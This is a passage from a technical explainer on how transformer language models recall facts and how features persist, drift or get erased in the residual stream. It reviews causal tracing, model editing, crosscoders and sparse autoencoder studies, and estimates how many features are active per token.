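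1. At "Music", the last token of the name, the early layers combine the tokens into a representation of the company. MLPs there add attributes of the company to the vector.
2. Attention carries information about the relation, "is owned by", to the last position of the prompt.
3. In the upper layers, attention heads at the last position read the vector at "Music" and write "Apple" into their own position.

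*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) provided the first evidence for the role of the name's last token. It used causal tracing, which *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes as three runs of the same prompt. The first run is normal. In the second, the researchers add random noise to the tokens of the name, so the model usually stops giving the right answer. The third run repeats the second but restores the vector from the first run at one position and one layer. If the answer becomes likely again, that vector contained the information the model needed.

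Meng and colleagues then changed facts by editing the weights of a single MLP. The edit adds one outer product to a matrix, which is also how the simple memory stores a new pair. It worked best in the middle layers, at the last token of the name. In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, editing layer 18 made the new fact carry over best to other wordings.

Successfully editing a fact at one layer doesn't prove that the model stored it there. Hase and colleagues later changed facts by editing layers other than those that causal tracing had identified. Geva and colleagues cite this result as a reason for their own study. An edit at one layer can override an answer that the model stores at another. *Factual Association*, a summary of this research, adds that an edit in one place often changes only part of what the model associates with the fact.

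Geva and colleagues therefore blocked parts of the computation instead of editing them. They used about 1,200 prompts for each of two models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion, and kept only prompts that the models answered correctly:

| What the researchers blocked | What happened |
|---|---|
| Attention from the last position to the name, in the middle and upper layers | The probability of the answer fell by up to 60% |
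| Attention from the last position to the other words, in somewhat earlier layers | The probability of the answer fell by 35% to 45% |
| The output of ten early MLPs at the name's last token (GPT-2) | The share of related words in the vector at layer 40 fell by about 88% |
| The output of attention at the same token (GPT-2) | The share of related words fell by less than 30% |

The first two results support the order of the steps, since information about the relation arrives before information about the name. The other two identify MLPs as the main source of the attributes. In experiments on the newer Qwen, Llama 3 and Mistral models, most recall also happened in the early and middle layers.

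The third step varies more. In GPT-2, an attention layer's output at the last position had the answer as its top word for 68% of the prompts, and an MLP's output there did for 31%. In 30% of the cases where attention supplied the answer (39% in GPT-J), some head stored the link between the name and the answer in its own weights. Such a head can produce "Apple" from the representation of the company, so the vector at "Music" doesn't need to contain "Apple" already.

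Attention heads can thus store facts too, which agrees with theory. Nichani and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can store a full table of subjects and relations in either its attention weights or its MLP, as long as the part it uses has enough parameters.

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that for a prompt like "The Colosseum is in the country of", several independent mechanisms produce outputs that add up on the right answer. One mechanism might favour all countries and another everything connected with the Colosseum. Neither alone would pick out Italy, but their sum could. Recall therefore uses several routes rather than a single chain of necessary steps, and blocking one route may understate its role because the others still work.

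Nobody has fully explained how the MLPs turn a name into its attributes. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) studied how a model recalls which sport an athlete plays. Five MLP layers they isolated from a trained language model could do this with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of athletes. They tried to work out what the individual neurons do, but concluded that they had mostly failed. The task offers few intermediate steps to discover, since an athlete's name rarely gives a clue to the sport. The layers may just store a table spread over many neurons, as the constructed MLPs do.

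### How many attributes the model adds

The vector at a name's last token can't depend on a question that comes later in the text. In "Beats Music is owned by", the vector at "Music" is the same as it would be in "Beats Music was founded in". The MLPs therefore can't select the owner at this point, and they add attributes that the rest of the prompt may never use.

Geva and colleagues estimated how many words related to a subject the layers add to the vector at the last token of its name. They used that vector to rank all the words in the model's vocabulary, then checked how many of the top 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. In the upper layers, close to 50% did, or about 25 words. Only 4% did for the average of the name's embeddings in GPT-2, so the layers had added nearly all of these words.

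For "Joe Montana", the top words in GPT-J included "football", "NFL", "quarterback", "career" and "retired". For "Iron Man", the top words in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". These words are associated with the subject but don't always reflect facts about it. The list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

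The 25 words could reflect fewer or more than 25 features. A single feature for American football could raise "football", "NFL" and "quarterback" together. The test also misses attributes that rank below the top 50 or that no single word expresses. The requested answer had an average rank of about 1,000 out of some 50,000 words in the vector at the name. The model may add many other attributes more strongly, or it may often not write the answer there at all, with an attention head supplying it instead. A few answers ranked very far down the list could also have skewed the average.

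The conversion into words is approximate, especially in early layers. The results are still consistent with the language model adding perhaps tens of attributes for a name, of which the prompt needs one, rather than everything its weights store about the subject.

### Facts that the text doesn't call up

GPT-J uses the same weights to recall facts about Joe Montana, the composer Ferruccio Busoni and Google's Chromecast. When it reads "Joe Montana", the top words in the vector are about football. "Piano" appears only when it reads Busoni's name, and "HDMI" only when it reads "Chromecast". The links that would produce those two words are still in the weights when it reads "Joe Montana", but the vector has no features for either word.

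A model can store far more facts than it writes at one position. The earlier example of synthetic biographies has 60 million facts, but a model that reads one person's name can write at most six of them into the vector at that position. Storing more people would take more weights, but the model would still have only six attributes to write for each name.

Replacing an MLP directly separates the two kinds of storage. Garcia and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on sentences about books and their authors, with the facts in a frozen MLP. They then swapped in an MLP with 10% of the facts changed, keeping the width and all the other weights the same. The transformer gave the new answers without further training, and scored 0.999 on a measure that combines correct edits, unchanged other facts and success with new wordings. The best competing editing method scored 0.550.

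Unused facts can add noise to the output, though they don't each need a separate feature in the vector. In the matrix memory, every stored pair contributes a little to every result, and near the limit the highest score for a wrong answer is as high as the score for the right one. An MLP can suppress much of this noise because its nonlinear step sets many small responses to zero. The remaining noise depends on how full the memory is, and it limits how many facts the weights can store reliably.

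The model may write attributes of a name in the prompt into the residual stream even when they aren't requested. If the question is only who owns Beats Music, for example, the model may still write the company's industry, products and founders into the vector at "Music". These features take up room in that vector even if nothing later in the text depends on them.

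## How long a feature stays in the residual stream

The attributes a model writes at the end of a name stay in the vector by default. Heads and MLPs only add to the vector, so whatever one layer writes is still part of the sum at the last layer. Elhage and colleagues write that information persists unless another layer actively deletes it.

How long features stay affects how many are present together. Suppose each of 32 layers writes ten new features at a position. If all of them stay, the active set grows to 320 by the last layer. If a tenth of the features present fade at each layer, it levels off at just under 100. (These numbers are invented.)

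Say layer 5 writes "basketball" with strength 3 along a direction a of length 1. At any later layer, a linear read-out along a gives

a · x = 3 + a · (everything else in the vector)

The 3 added along a for basketball stays in the sum, but the feature can still become unreadable. A later layer may cancel it by adding −3 along a, or the rest of the vector may grow so large that 3 no longer stands out. The model may also begin to represent basketball along a different direction, which later layers then read instead of a.

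### Layers that cancel earlier writes

Elhage and colleagues expected models to delete some features because so many components share the stream. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier MLPs together have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the later MLPs. Deleting a feature that no later layer needs would reduce interference for the remaining features.

Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this "memory management" in the weights. Some MLP neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights. If a is the direction for basketball, a neuron with input weights a and output weights −a would respond to basketball at strength 3 by adding −3a, which cancels the feature. Some attention heads attend mainly to their own position and seem to write back the negative of what they read there. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that these components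 may delete information only under certain conditions.

Complete removal is possible in principle. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) gives explicit weights for an MLP that cancels the entire vector it reads. It needs two neurons per dimension, because −f(x) + f(−x) = −x when f sets negative numbers to zero. The total is 2*d* neurons, half of an MLP with 4*d*. The construction leaves out the rescaling before each reading. With rescaling, the neuron that deletes basketball reads 3 divided by a number that depends on the rest of the vector, so it will sometimes remove too much and sometimes too little. It also reads and subtracts any interference along a.

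Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found removal in a trained model with four layers and a width of 512. For each head and MLP, they calculated how much of its output was still in the vector at later layers:

share remaining = (later vector · output) / (output · output)

For one head in the first layer, the share of its output still in the residual stream stayed near 1 until the third layer's attention heads, where it dropped to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in the third layer wrote in the opposite direction to that output, and together they typically removed about 91% of it.

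To test whether the erasing heads were responding to the first head's output or writing in the opposite direction for unrelated reasons, the researchers hid that output from them while leaving it in the stream. The share remaining after the third layer's attention was then 0.91, so most of the removal depends on the heads reading what they remove. The share still fell at later points, which suggests that other components also erase this output.

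The experiment covers a single head in a very small model, so it shows that trained models can erase features but not how often they do. An earlier version of *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* describes clean-up as a four-step pattern that ends with the model reusing the cleared direction. We would expect this reuse if the model cleared the direction because it was short of room.

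Erasure also makes it risky to judge a component by what it writes. The first head's output appeared to favour "bottom" as the next word after "either on the top or on the", but it appeared to do so just as much when the researchers gave the head unrelated text. Later heads cancelled much of this apparent contribution before it reached the model's prediction.

### Later writes that outgrow earlier ones

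A feature can also fade without any layer cancelling it. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) measured the average length of the residual stream vector over 10 million tokens and found that it increases across layers, as Heimersheim and Turner had reported in 2023. Each layer rescales the vector before reading it, so as the vector grows, a feature of constant strength becomes a smaller part of what later layers read.

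For example, if the vector's length grows from 30 to 60, basketball at strength 3 falls from 10% of the length to 5%. This would take about 14 layers at a growth rate of 5% per layer. Interference also grows. If the rest of the vector points in a random direction, its overlap with the feature's direction is about its length divided by √*d*. At a width of 4,096, that is about 0.5 when the length is 30 and 0.9 when it is 60, so a feature at strength 3 still stands out, but only half as clearly. This growth weakens old features gradually, and a later layer can compensate by writing the feature again.

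*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) measured how much of a written direction survives to the output of a model with 12 layers and a width of 768. A write before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction, while a write in the last third of the model kept up to eight tenths, except in the final layer, where writes survived less well. These figures combine all the effects on a write before the output, so they don't separate cancellation from growth.

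### Word pieces after the model has recognised the word

A token may be only a piece of a word. The name "Busoni", for example, might consist of the tokens "Bus" and "oni". Once the early layers have recognised the composer at "oni", the separate pieces are of little use, and an association with buses could even be harmful. We would therefore expect a model to remove information about the pieces early on.

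Oskin's results fit this expectation, at least for input tokens in general. The bottom two layers erase the token from its original embedding direction but store it in other directions, which don't line up with any token. In the earlier Michael Jordan example, "the token is 'Jordan'" still had a strength of 2.1 after layer 16. In a model like Oskin's, a read-out along the original embedding direction would recover little of it, but one along the new direction could still work. Oskin's measurement doesn't show whether models clear the pieces of a recognised word more thoroughly than they clear whole words.

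### Texas as a step between Dallas and Austin

Some features are useful only for a few layers. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, continues "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A model can first work out that the state is Texas, but "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

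They used a cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*. An SAE rebuilds the vector it reads, whereas a transcoder predicts what the MLPs will write. Each latent of a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer, then contributes to the predicted output of the MLP at that layer and at every later one. The predicted output at layer 3, for instance, is

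ŷ₃ = W₁→₃ a₁ + W₂→₃ a₂ + W₃→₃ a₃

Here a₁ lists the strengths of the latents that read at layer 1, and W₁→₃ contains the directions these latents write at layer 3. Training penalises errors in the predicted outputs and the use of many latents at once. If several consecutive MLPs strengthen the same feature, the transcoder needs only one latent for it. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million latents across all layers.

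The researchers then replaced the MLPs with the transcoder, kept the attention patterns from the original run, and added a correction for the transcoder's errors. In this setup, the direct effect of one latent on another is the first latent's strength multiplied by a fixed weight. An attribution graph shows these effects as arrows between latents and leaves out those with little influence on the answer.

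In the graph for this prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". A more direct route from Dallas to Austin also contributes. The graph describes a replacement for the model, so the researchers tested its account on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model must write the Texas features and use them while producing this one answer.

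The example is favourable, since Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But other models seem to take the same intermediate step. In *ADAG* (2026), altering a group of features labelled "Dallas Texas" in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct left the probability of "Austin" at 53%, while altering several less relevant groups left it at 94% to 97%. Altering a group related to capital cities made the model answer "Texas" with 93% probability. The intermediate result was probably available at the position where the model had to answer.

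*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) tests 100 such questions, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. An automated method found features for this step in 97 of the graphs. Suppressing these features made the right answer less likely, and doubling their strength made it more likely.

The graph shows that the model uses Texas after the Dallas features and before those that promote "Austin". It doesn't show whether the model then removes Texas. Each arrow adds up everything a latent has written at the layers before the arrow's target, so if the latent writes Texas at layer 10 and its negative at layer 15, an arrow to a later layer shows only the net effect. A neuron that clears Texas after its last use might also affect the answer too little to appear in the graph. Researchers could find out by measuring the Texas direction at every later layer, as Janiak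 and colleagues did for their attention head. If no layer cancels it, Texas stays in the residual stream after the model has settled on "Austin".

### Crosscoders and drifting directions

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) extended the SAE to several layers to follow features through a whole model. A crosscoder reads the vectors from all layers at one position and computes a single strength for each latent. It then rebuilds every layer's vector from these strengths, using a separate direction for each latent at each layer. The length of a latent's direction at a layer indicates how strongly the feature appears there.

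Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer model and plotted these lengths for 50 random latents. Most latents peaked at one layer and weakened on both sides. Some weakened abruptly, but the decline was often gradual, and many latents kept substantial strength across most or even all layers. Their directions were much more stable from layer to layer than chance would predict, but still drifted substantially, even across layers where the latent remained strong. The researchers presented these results as preliminary.

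With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder did substantially better than 18 separate SAEs on the training objective, which rewards accuracy and using few latents at a time. The separate SAEs evidently use many of their latents for features that other layers' SAEs have already learned.

A second type of crosscoder, which compared the vector before an MLP with the MLP's output, suggests a cause for the drift. Its latents fell into three clusters, for features found only before the MLP, only in its output, or in both. When a feature was found in both places, its two directions were only weakly related, so MLPs appear to write many existing features again along new directions.

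Suppose the basketball feature has strength 3 along direction a, and an MLP adds it again with strength 2 along a direction at right angles to a. The combined direction is now 34 degrees away from a. After four such additions, each at right angles to a and to the others, it is 53 degrees away. A read-out along a still gives 3, apart from interference and rescaling, so layers that use the old direction can still read the feature after it has drifted a long way. That reading disappears only if some layer cancels the original part.

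Two other results support the idea that layers rewrite much of what they receive. In Oskin's model, three quarters of what a layer adds is a fixed linear function of the vector it received. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) predicted the vectors at later layers of Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 9B by multiplying an earlier layer's vector by a fixed matrix and adding a constant. The predictions explained much of the variation, though less in Gemma when the layers were further apart. Such a matrix can map a feature's old direction to a new one, so this result shows that information persists but not that features keep the same directions.

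### One direction for all layers

The multi-layer SAE of Lawson and colleagues gives each latent the same direction at every layer. They trained it on vectors from all layers, treating each vector as a separate example, so a latent can be active at one layer and inactive at the next. The main versions had 64 times as many latents as the model's width and used 32 for each vector. For a single token, a latent was often active at only one layer, and that layer could differ from token to token. Lawson and colleagues had expected latents to switch on at some layer and stay on.

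They measured this spread by the variance of the layers at which a latent is active. If a latent is active only at layer 5 for one token and only at layer 9 for another, its variance is 0 for each token but 4 over both. In Pythia models, a latent's variance over all tokens was on average 54% to 88% of the total variance over all latents. Its variance for a single token was about 1% to 10% of its variance over all tokens. In larger models, latents were active at more layers, and the residual stream vectors changed less from one layer to the next.

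Using exactly 32 latents per vector may make features look shorter-lived than they are. A feature that drops from 30th to 40th strongest disappears from the results even if its strength hardly changes.

### Why the two methods disagree

Crosscoders find many features that span most layers, while the multi-layer SAE finds features active at single layers. One reason is that a crosscoder treats activity at two layers as the same feature if it occurs on the same tokens, whatever its direction, while a multi-layer SAE does so if the direction is the same. If a feature's direction turned by 45 degrees at each layer, it would be at right angles to its original direction after two layers. A crosscoder could represent this feature with one latent at every layer, but a multi-layer SAE would need several latents, each active for only a few layers.

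Lawson and colleagues tested this explanation with a tuned lens, a learned transformation that translates each layer's vectors into the coordinates of the last layer. If drift were the main cause of the brief activity, correcting for it should make latents stay active much longer. For single tokens, activity spread over only modestly more layers. Over all tokens, the average variance fell to between 37% and 41% of the total. Drift that is the same for every token would also make each latent active at the same layers every time, which did not happen.

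The crosscoder can't show that a feature occupies different layers on different tokens, because it gives each latent one strength per token and multiplies it by a fixed profile across layers. If a feature appears at layer 5 on some tokens and at layer 9 on others, the profile has to cover both layers, and the feature seems to last longer than it does on any one token. The crosscoder's long spans are therefore closer to the multi-layer SAE's results over all tokens than to its results for single tokens, so the two sets of findings may be partly compatible. Neither method measures how long a feature lasts on one token while also allowing its direction to change.

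### When three features look like thirteen

The definition of a feature also affects the total. Lindsey and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which features 1 and 2 are present from layer L onwards. MLPs at layers L+2 and L+3 combine them into feature 3, and all three persist to layer L+4. Separate dictionaries for the five layers would contain these entries:

| Layer | Features present | Entries in that layer's dictionary |
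|---|---|---|
| L | 1, 2 | 2 |
| L+1 | 1, 2 | 2 |
| L+2 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| L+3 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| L+4 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| Total | 3 different features | 13 |

An ideal crosscoder would have three latents. Adding up the entries in the single-layer dictionaries gives 13, because this counts features 1 and 2 five times each and feature 3 three times. A circuit diagram based on those 13 entries would need many arrows that only connect a feature to itself one layer later. Estimating how many features the model has in total from single-layer dictionaries requires knowing which entries at different layers are the same feature.

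### Matching features between adjacent layers

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, compared 12 SAEs, one for each layer of GPT-2 small, with 24,576 latents each. They recorded when each latent was active over 10 million tokens and correlated latents in adjacent layers. If a latent had a correlation of at least 0.95 with one in the next layer, they counted the feature as passed on. A feature for panic and fear met this threshold from layer to layer at the start of the model.

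More than half of the features at each layer had no counterpart in the next layer, and a similar share had none in the layer before. In the later layers, the share rose to 80%. The missing features could still have been in the next layer's vectors if its SAE had failed to learn them. Balcells and colleagues therefore searched the part of each vector that the SAE couldn't rebuild, but found no evidence of them there. They suggest that the features may have split or merged. For example, a feature for "evidence" in several contexts was followed in a later layer by one for evidence in court.

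The model's actual feature turnover may be lower than these figures. SAE training is partly random, so two SAEs may divide the same information into slightly different latents whose correlation falls below 0.95. With this threshold, a feature that becomes slightly more specific also counts as one feature disappearing and another appearing.

In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) traced where features in Gemma 2 2B came from. For each latent, they found the closest directions in the SAEs for the previous layer, the current MLP and the current attention heads, then checked which of these were active at the same time as the latent. After layer 18 of 26, fewer features came from MLPs and most came from the previous layer. Balcells and colleagues had found the opposite trend, with more turnover in late layers,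 but they studied a different model and used a much stricter test.

Laptev and colleagues also removed matched features from the vector to see whether the later latent switched off. Removing the closest match worked much better than removing one chosen at random from the five closest, so the matches do reflect some causal connection. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) reports a test that replaces a layer with matched features from an earlier one. This made the model's predictions worse than only rebuilding the vectors with an SAE did, so even matched features are not exact copies of each other.

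### How much turnover adds to the stock

If features change between layers, a model can have more features in total than any one layer's dictionary contains. Suppose every layer has a dictionary of *m* features, a share r of them is new at each layer, and features that disappear never return. The number of different features across all layers is then

*m* × (1 + r × (number of layers − 1))

With 32 layers and 10 million features per layer, as in the Michael Jordan example, this gives:

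| Share of features new at each layer | Different features in the model | Average number of layers per feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 million | 32 |
| 1% | 13 million | 24 |
| 10% | 41 million | 7.8 |
| 50% | 165 million | 1.9 |
| 80% | 258 million | 1.2 |

If most features persist from one layer to the next, turnover adds little to the total. If 1% of features are replaced at each layer, the whole model has only 31% more features than a single layer. Reaching the hypothetical total of 50 million would require a turnover of about 13% per layer, if every feature in that total had a direction at some layer.

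For the GPT-2 small SAEs, which have 24,576 latents per layer, the formula gives about 38,000 different features at a turnover of 5%, 160,000 at 50% and 240,000 at 80%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the test for matching features. A feature that changes direction or becomes more specific may be wrongly counted as new, which inflates the total.

If a model replaces features from layer to layer, its total number of features can be at most the number of layers times the size of the largest layer's dictionary. If GPT-3 gave every feature its own orthogonal direction and replaced all of them at each of its 96 layers, it could represent 96 × 12,288 features, or about 1.2 million, but none would last longer than one layer. To represent many millions, it would need more than *d* features in the dictionaries of individual layers, which requires superposition.

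## How many features are active at one layer and token

The active set at a position contains every feature that some layer has written there and no later layer has removed. The vector alone doesn't determine the set's size, *k*, because sets of different sizes can add up to the same vector. Suppose a layer with two dimensions has three feature directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (0.6, 0.8) could be the third feature at strength 1, or the first two at strengths 0.6 and 0.8, so *k* could be 1 or 2. When a layer's dictionary has more than *d* features, most vectors have many decompositions.

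An SAE is trained to rebuild the vector from few active latents, and the average number active, its L0, is the usual estimate of *k*. But allowing more active latents nearly always makes the rebuilt vector a little more accurate, so researchers have to choose how many to allow.

### L0 in published dictionaries

Many researchers fix the number of active latents in advance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) kept the 64 strongest latents for each vector and set the rest to zero. A variant of this method, BatchTopK, fixes only the average over a batch of tokens, so one token can have more active latents than another. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) set this average to 20. Other SAEs penalise active latents, so their L0 depends on the strength of the penalty.

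Gemma Scope 2, a collection of open SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, includes several for the same vectors. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) lists their target ranges as 10–20, 30–60 and 60–150 active latents.

| Model and layer | Latents | L0 | Variance left unexplained | What determined L0 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | 1, 4 and 34 million | under 300 | up to 35% | penalty | Templeton and colleagues |
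| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 16,384 | 19 | 7% | average fixed at 20 | Luo and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 16,384 | 20 | 27% | average fixed at 20 | Luo and colleagues |
| GPT-2, middle layer | 4*d* | 64 | 0.4% | fixed at 64 | Delisle and Tan |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, middle layer | 4*d* | 64 | 0.04% | fixed at 64 | Delisle and Tan |
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B, various layers | 16,000 or 262,000 | 10 to 150 | varies | target range | *Beyond a Bag of Features* |
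| 18-layer model, MLP outputs | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% | penalty | Ameisen and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, MLP outputs | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% | penalty | Ameisen and colleagues |

The fixed and target L0 values are not findings about the models. Neither is the L0 of close to 100 in the recommended SAEs from the older Gemma Scope collection, which *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* uses. Large models can also have SAEs with a low L0. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses SAEs with an L0 of 10 to 20 for a model with 27 billion parameters.

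For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues chose a penalty that tended to produce interpretable latents, but they had little confidence that it was the best.

The last two rows count features of cross-layer transcoders, which reconstruct the outputs of the MLPs rather than the residual stream. Ameisen and colleagues define L0 as the number of features active per token, which suggests a total over all layers. If so, the 235 features for Claude 3.5 Haiku represent what all its MLPs add at one position, except for what the transcoder misses. The residual stream also contains the token's embedding and whatever attention heads have copied into it.

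### What happens when L0 is wrong

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value and that an SAE trained with another value learns the wrong features. They started with artificial data whose true features they knew. One dataset had 50 features at right angles in 100 dimensions, with 11 present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all 50 features. With an L0 of 18, some latents mixed several features, though many were still correct. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture.

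A two-feature example shows why. Suppose that feature 1 occurs alone 40% of the time, both features occur together 40% of the time, and neither occurs otherwise. Both have strength 1, and the SAE may use only one latent per vector. If its latent points along feature 1, the SAE misses feature 2 whenever both occur, and its average squared error is 0.4. If the latent is instead a mixture of 60% feature 1 and 40% feature 2, the SAE is slightly wrong in both situations, but the average error falls to about 0.15. Training minimises this error, so it favours the mixture. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove more generally that, for features at right angles, the true directions don't give the lowest error if some inputs contain more features than the number of latents the SAE may use per vector.

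The mixtures follow the correlations in the data. A latent contains a positive amount of features that often occur with its own feature, and a negative amount of features that rarely do. A latent for French poetry might therefore contain a small negative amount of a Harry Potter feature.

This undermines the common practice of comparing SAEs by how accurately they rebuild the vectors at a given L0. On the data with 50 features, the trained SAE with an L0 of 5 had an error of 2.73, while an SAE that used the true directions at the same L0 had an error of 4.88, so anyone choosing by error would pick the wrong SAE. Raising L0 to 11 later in training didn't fully repair the latents, but starting with L0 too high and lowering it to 11 worked.

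### Finding the right L0 in a language model

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing in the latents. They averaged the absolute cosine similarity between the directions of every pair of latents. If two latents both contain the same third feature, at say 0.3 of their length, that feature adds 0.09 to their cosine. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B, which has a width of 2,304, have an absolute cosine of about 0.02, so widespread mixing should raise the average. In the artificial data, the average was lowest at the true L0, and this roughly held even with 50 features in 40 dimensions.

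They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using a range of L0 values. In both models, the average cosine rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. They also tested the SAEs on over 100 classification tasks, using simple classifiers limited to a few latents, such as 16. Accuracy peaked at about the same L0. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they estimated the right L0 to be 200 to 250. Most open SAEs with a published L0 have an L0 below 100, so they concluded that it is too low in most commonly used SAEs.

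The test is better at ruling out low L0 values than high ones. At layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, the average cosine hardly changed over a wide range of L0 above 200. With SAEs that learn a separate threshold for each latent, the minimum at layer 12 moved to an L0 between 250 and 300. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed, so a single L0 may not suit every latent.

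The right L0 also depends on the size of the SAE. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE with only 25 latents on the data with 50 features, the best L0 was near 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features were present on average. The figure of 200 to 250 may likewise leave out features too rare for an SAE with 32,768 latents to learn.

Rare features may add little to the number active at once, because each is absent from nearly every token. Suppose feature frequencies roughly follow the same pattern as word frequencies, so that the *n*th most common feature is active on a share of tokens proportional to 1/*n* (or on every token, for the most common ones). If the 32,768 most common features average 225 active per token, a dictionary of 10 million would average about 385, less than twice as many from a dictionary about 300 times larger. This estimate depends on the assumed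 frequencies, which nobody has tested for a full layer dictionary.

### Features in the unexplained part

If an SAE can't fully rebuild a vector, the missing part may contain more features. The usual accuracy scores can hide how large this part is. Delisle and Tan found that a single direction accounts for between 70% and 99.9% of the variation in the middle layers of ten models. Early MLPs cause this by writing a few extremely large activations at certain tokens. SAEs rebuild this direction almost perfectly, which makes the overall score look excellent.

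In GPT-2, the dominant direction accounts for 97% of the variation. The SAE leaves 0.4% of the total variation unexplained, but nearly all of this is in the other 3%, so the SAE misses about 14% of the variation outside the dominant direction. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the SAE misses 0.04% of the total variation but 33% of the variation outside the dominant direction. Across the models tested, SAEs with 64 active latents missed between 12% and 33% of this remaining variation.

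A small unexplained share of the variation can contain many weak features, because a feature's contribution grows with the square of its strength. Suppose 64 features of strength 1, with nearly orthogonal directions, account for 80% of a vector's squared length. The other 20% could come from 16 more features of strength 1, about 180 of strength 0.3, or 1,600 of strength 0.1.

Some of the error evidently has causes other than too few latents. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, the remaining error in Qwen fell by 34% with the same 64 latents. In the other models, it fell by at most 5%.

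The dominant direction can also make L0 too high, because one direction in the model can account for several active latents. The SAEs often reconstructed it from several latents whose other components cancelled out, and each dictionary had between 38 and 106 such latents.

### Features present on many tokens

SAE training favours latents that are rarely active, but some properties apply to a large share of tokens. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes several such latents in GPT-2 small. One is active on about 40% of tokens and grows stronger later in the text. Another is active on about 35% and is stronger near the beginning. A third is active on about 20% and responds to repetition. The two position latents would probably be active more often if the SAE could use more latents per token, because a fixed limit can exclude a weak feature that is always present when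 other features are stronger.

The frequently active latents could be a by-product of SAE training rather than features of the model. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing the directions of these latents from the vectors and training new SAEs on the result. The new SAEs developed far fewer frequently active latents, which suggests that the directions belong to the residual stream. Such features would add a similar number to the count of active features at nearly every token, but the experiment doesn't establish how many there are.

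These latents often come in pairs that point in opposite directions, so counting latents can again exaggerate the number of features. In GPT-2 small, the less active latent of such a pair seemed to have no meaning of its own. It may only cancel false activations of the other latent.

### Features for later tokens

A position also carries features that aren't needed to predict the next token. In the Michael Jordan example, the basketball feature at "Jordan" may be of little use until the model has to predict what follows "plays". *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) describes two ways training can produce these features. In pre-caching, a feature improves a prediction at a later position, where an attention head reads it. In circuit sharing, a feature that is useful at some positions also appears at others, because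 the model applies the same weights at every position.

Rofin and colleagues studied a small model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Many squares on the board don't affect which moves are legal next, yet the model represented these squares too, though less accurately than the others. The researchers retrained the model and measured which parts of each training update brought it closer to representing a square. For squares that didn't affect the next move, they found no clear contribution from the next prediction, but pre-caching and circuit sharing both contributed.

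They also trained small language models on children's stories and blocked pre-caching in some of them. Blocking it raised the average prediction loss from 2.53 to 3.29, so these models gave the correct token roughly half as much probability. Parts of speech were still about as easy to read from the vectors, so the models didn't need pre-caching for simple grammar.

Rofin and colleagues didn't count how many active features serve later positions, but the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues give a rough idea of how many matter little for the next token. Ameisen and colleagues could usually remove about nine tenths of a graph's nodes and lose only about a fifth of the behaviour it explained. Some of the removed features may be useful at later positions, and others may have no use in that text. Either way, counting only the features behind one prediction would greatly underestimate *k*.

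### Features that persist across tokens

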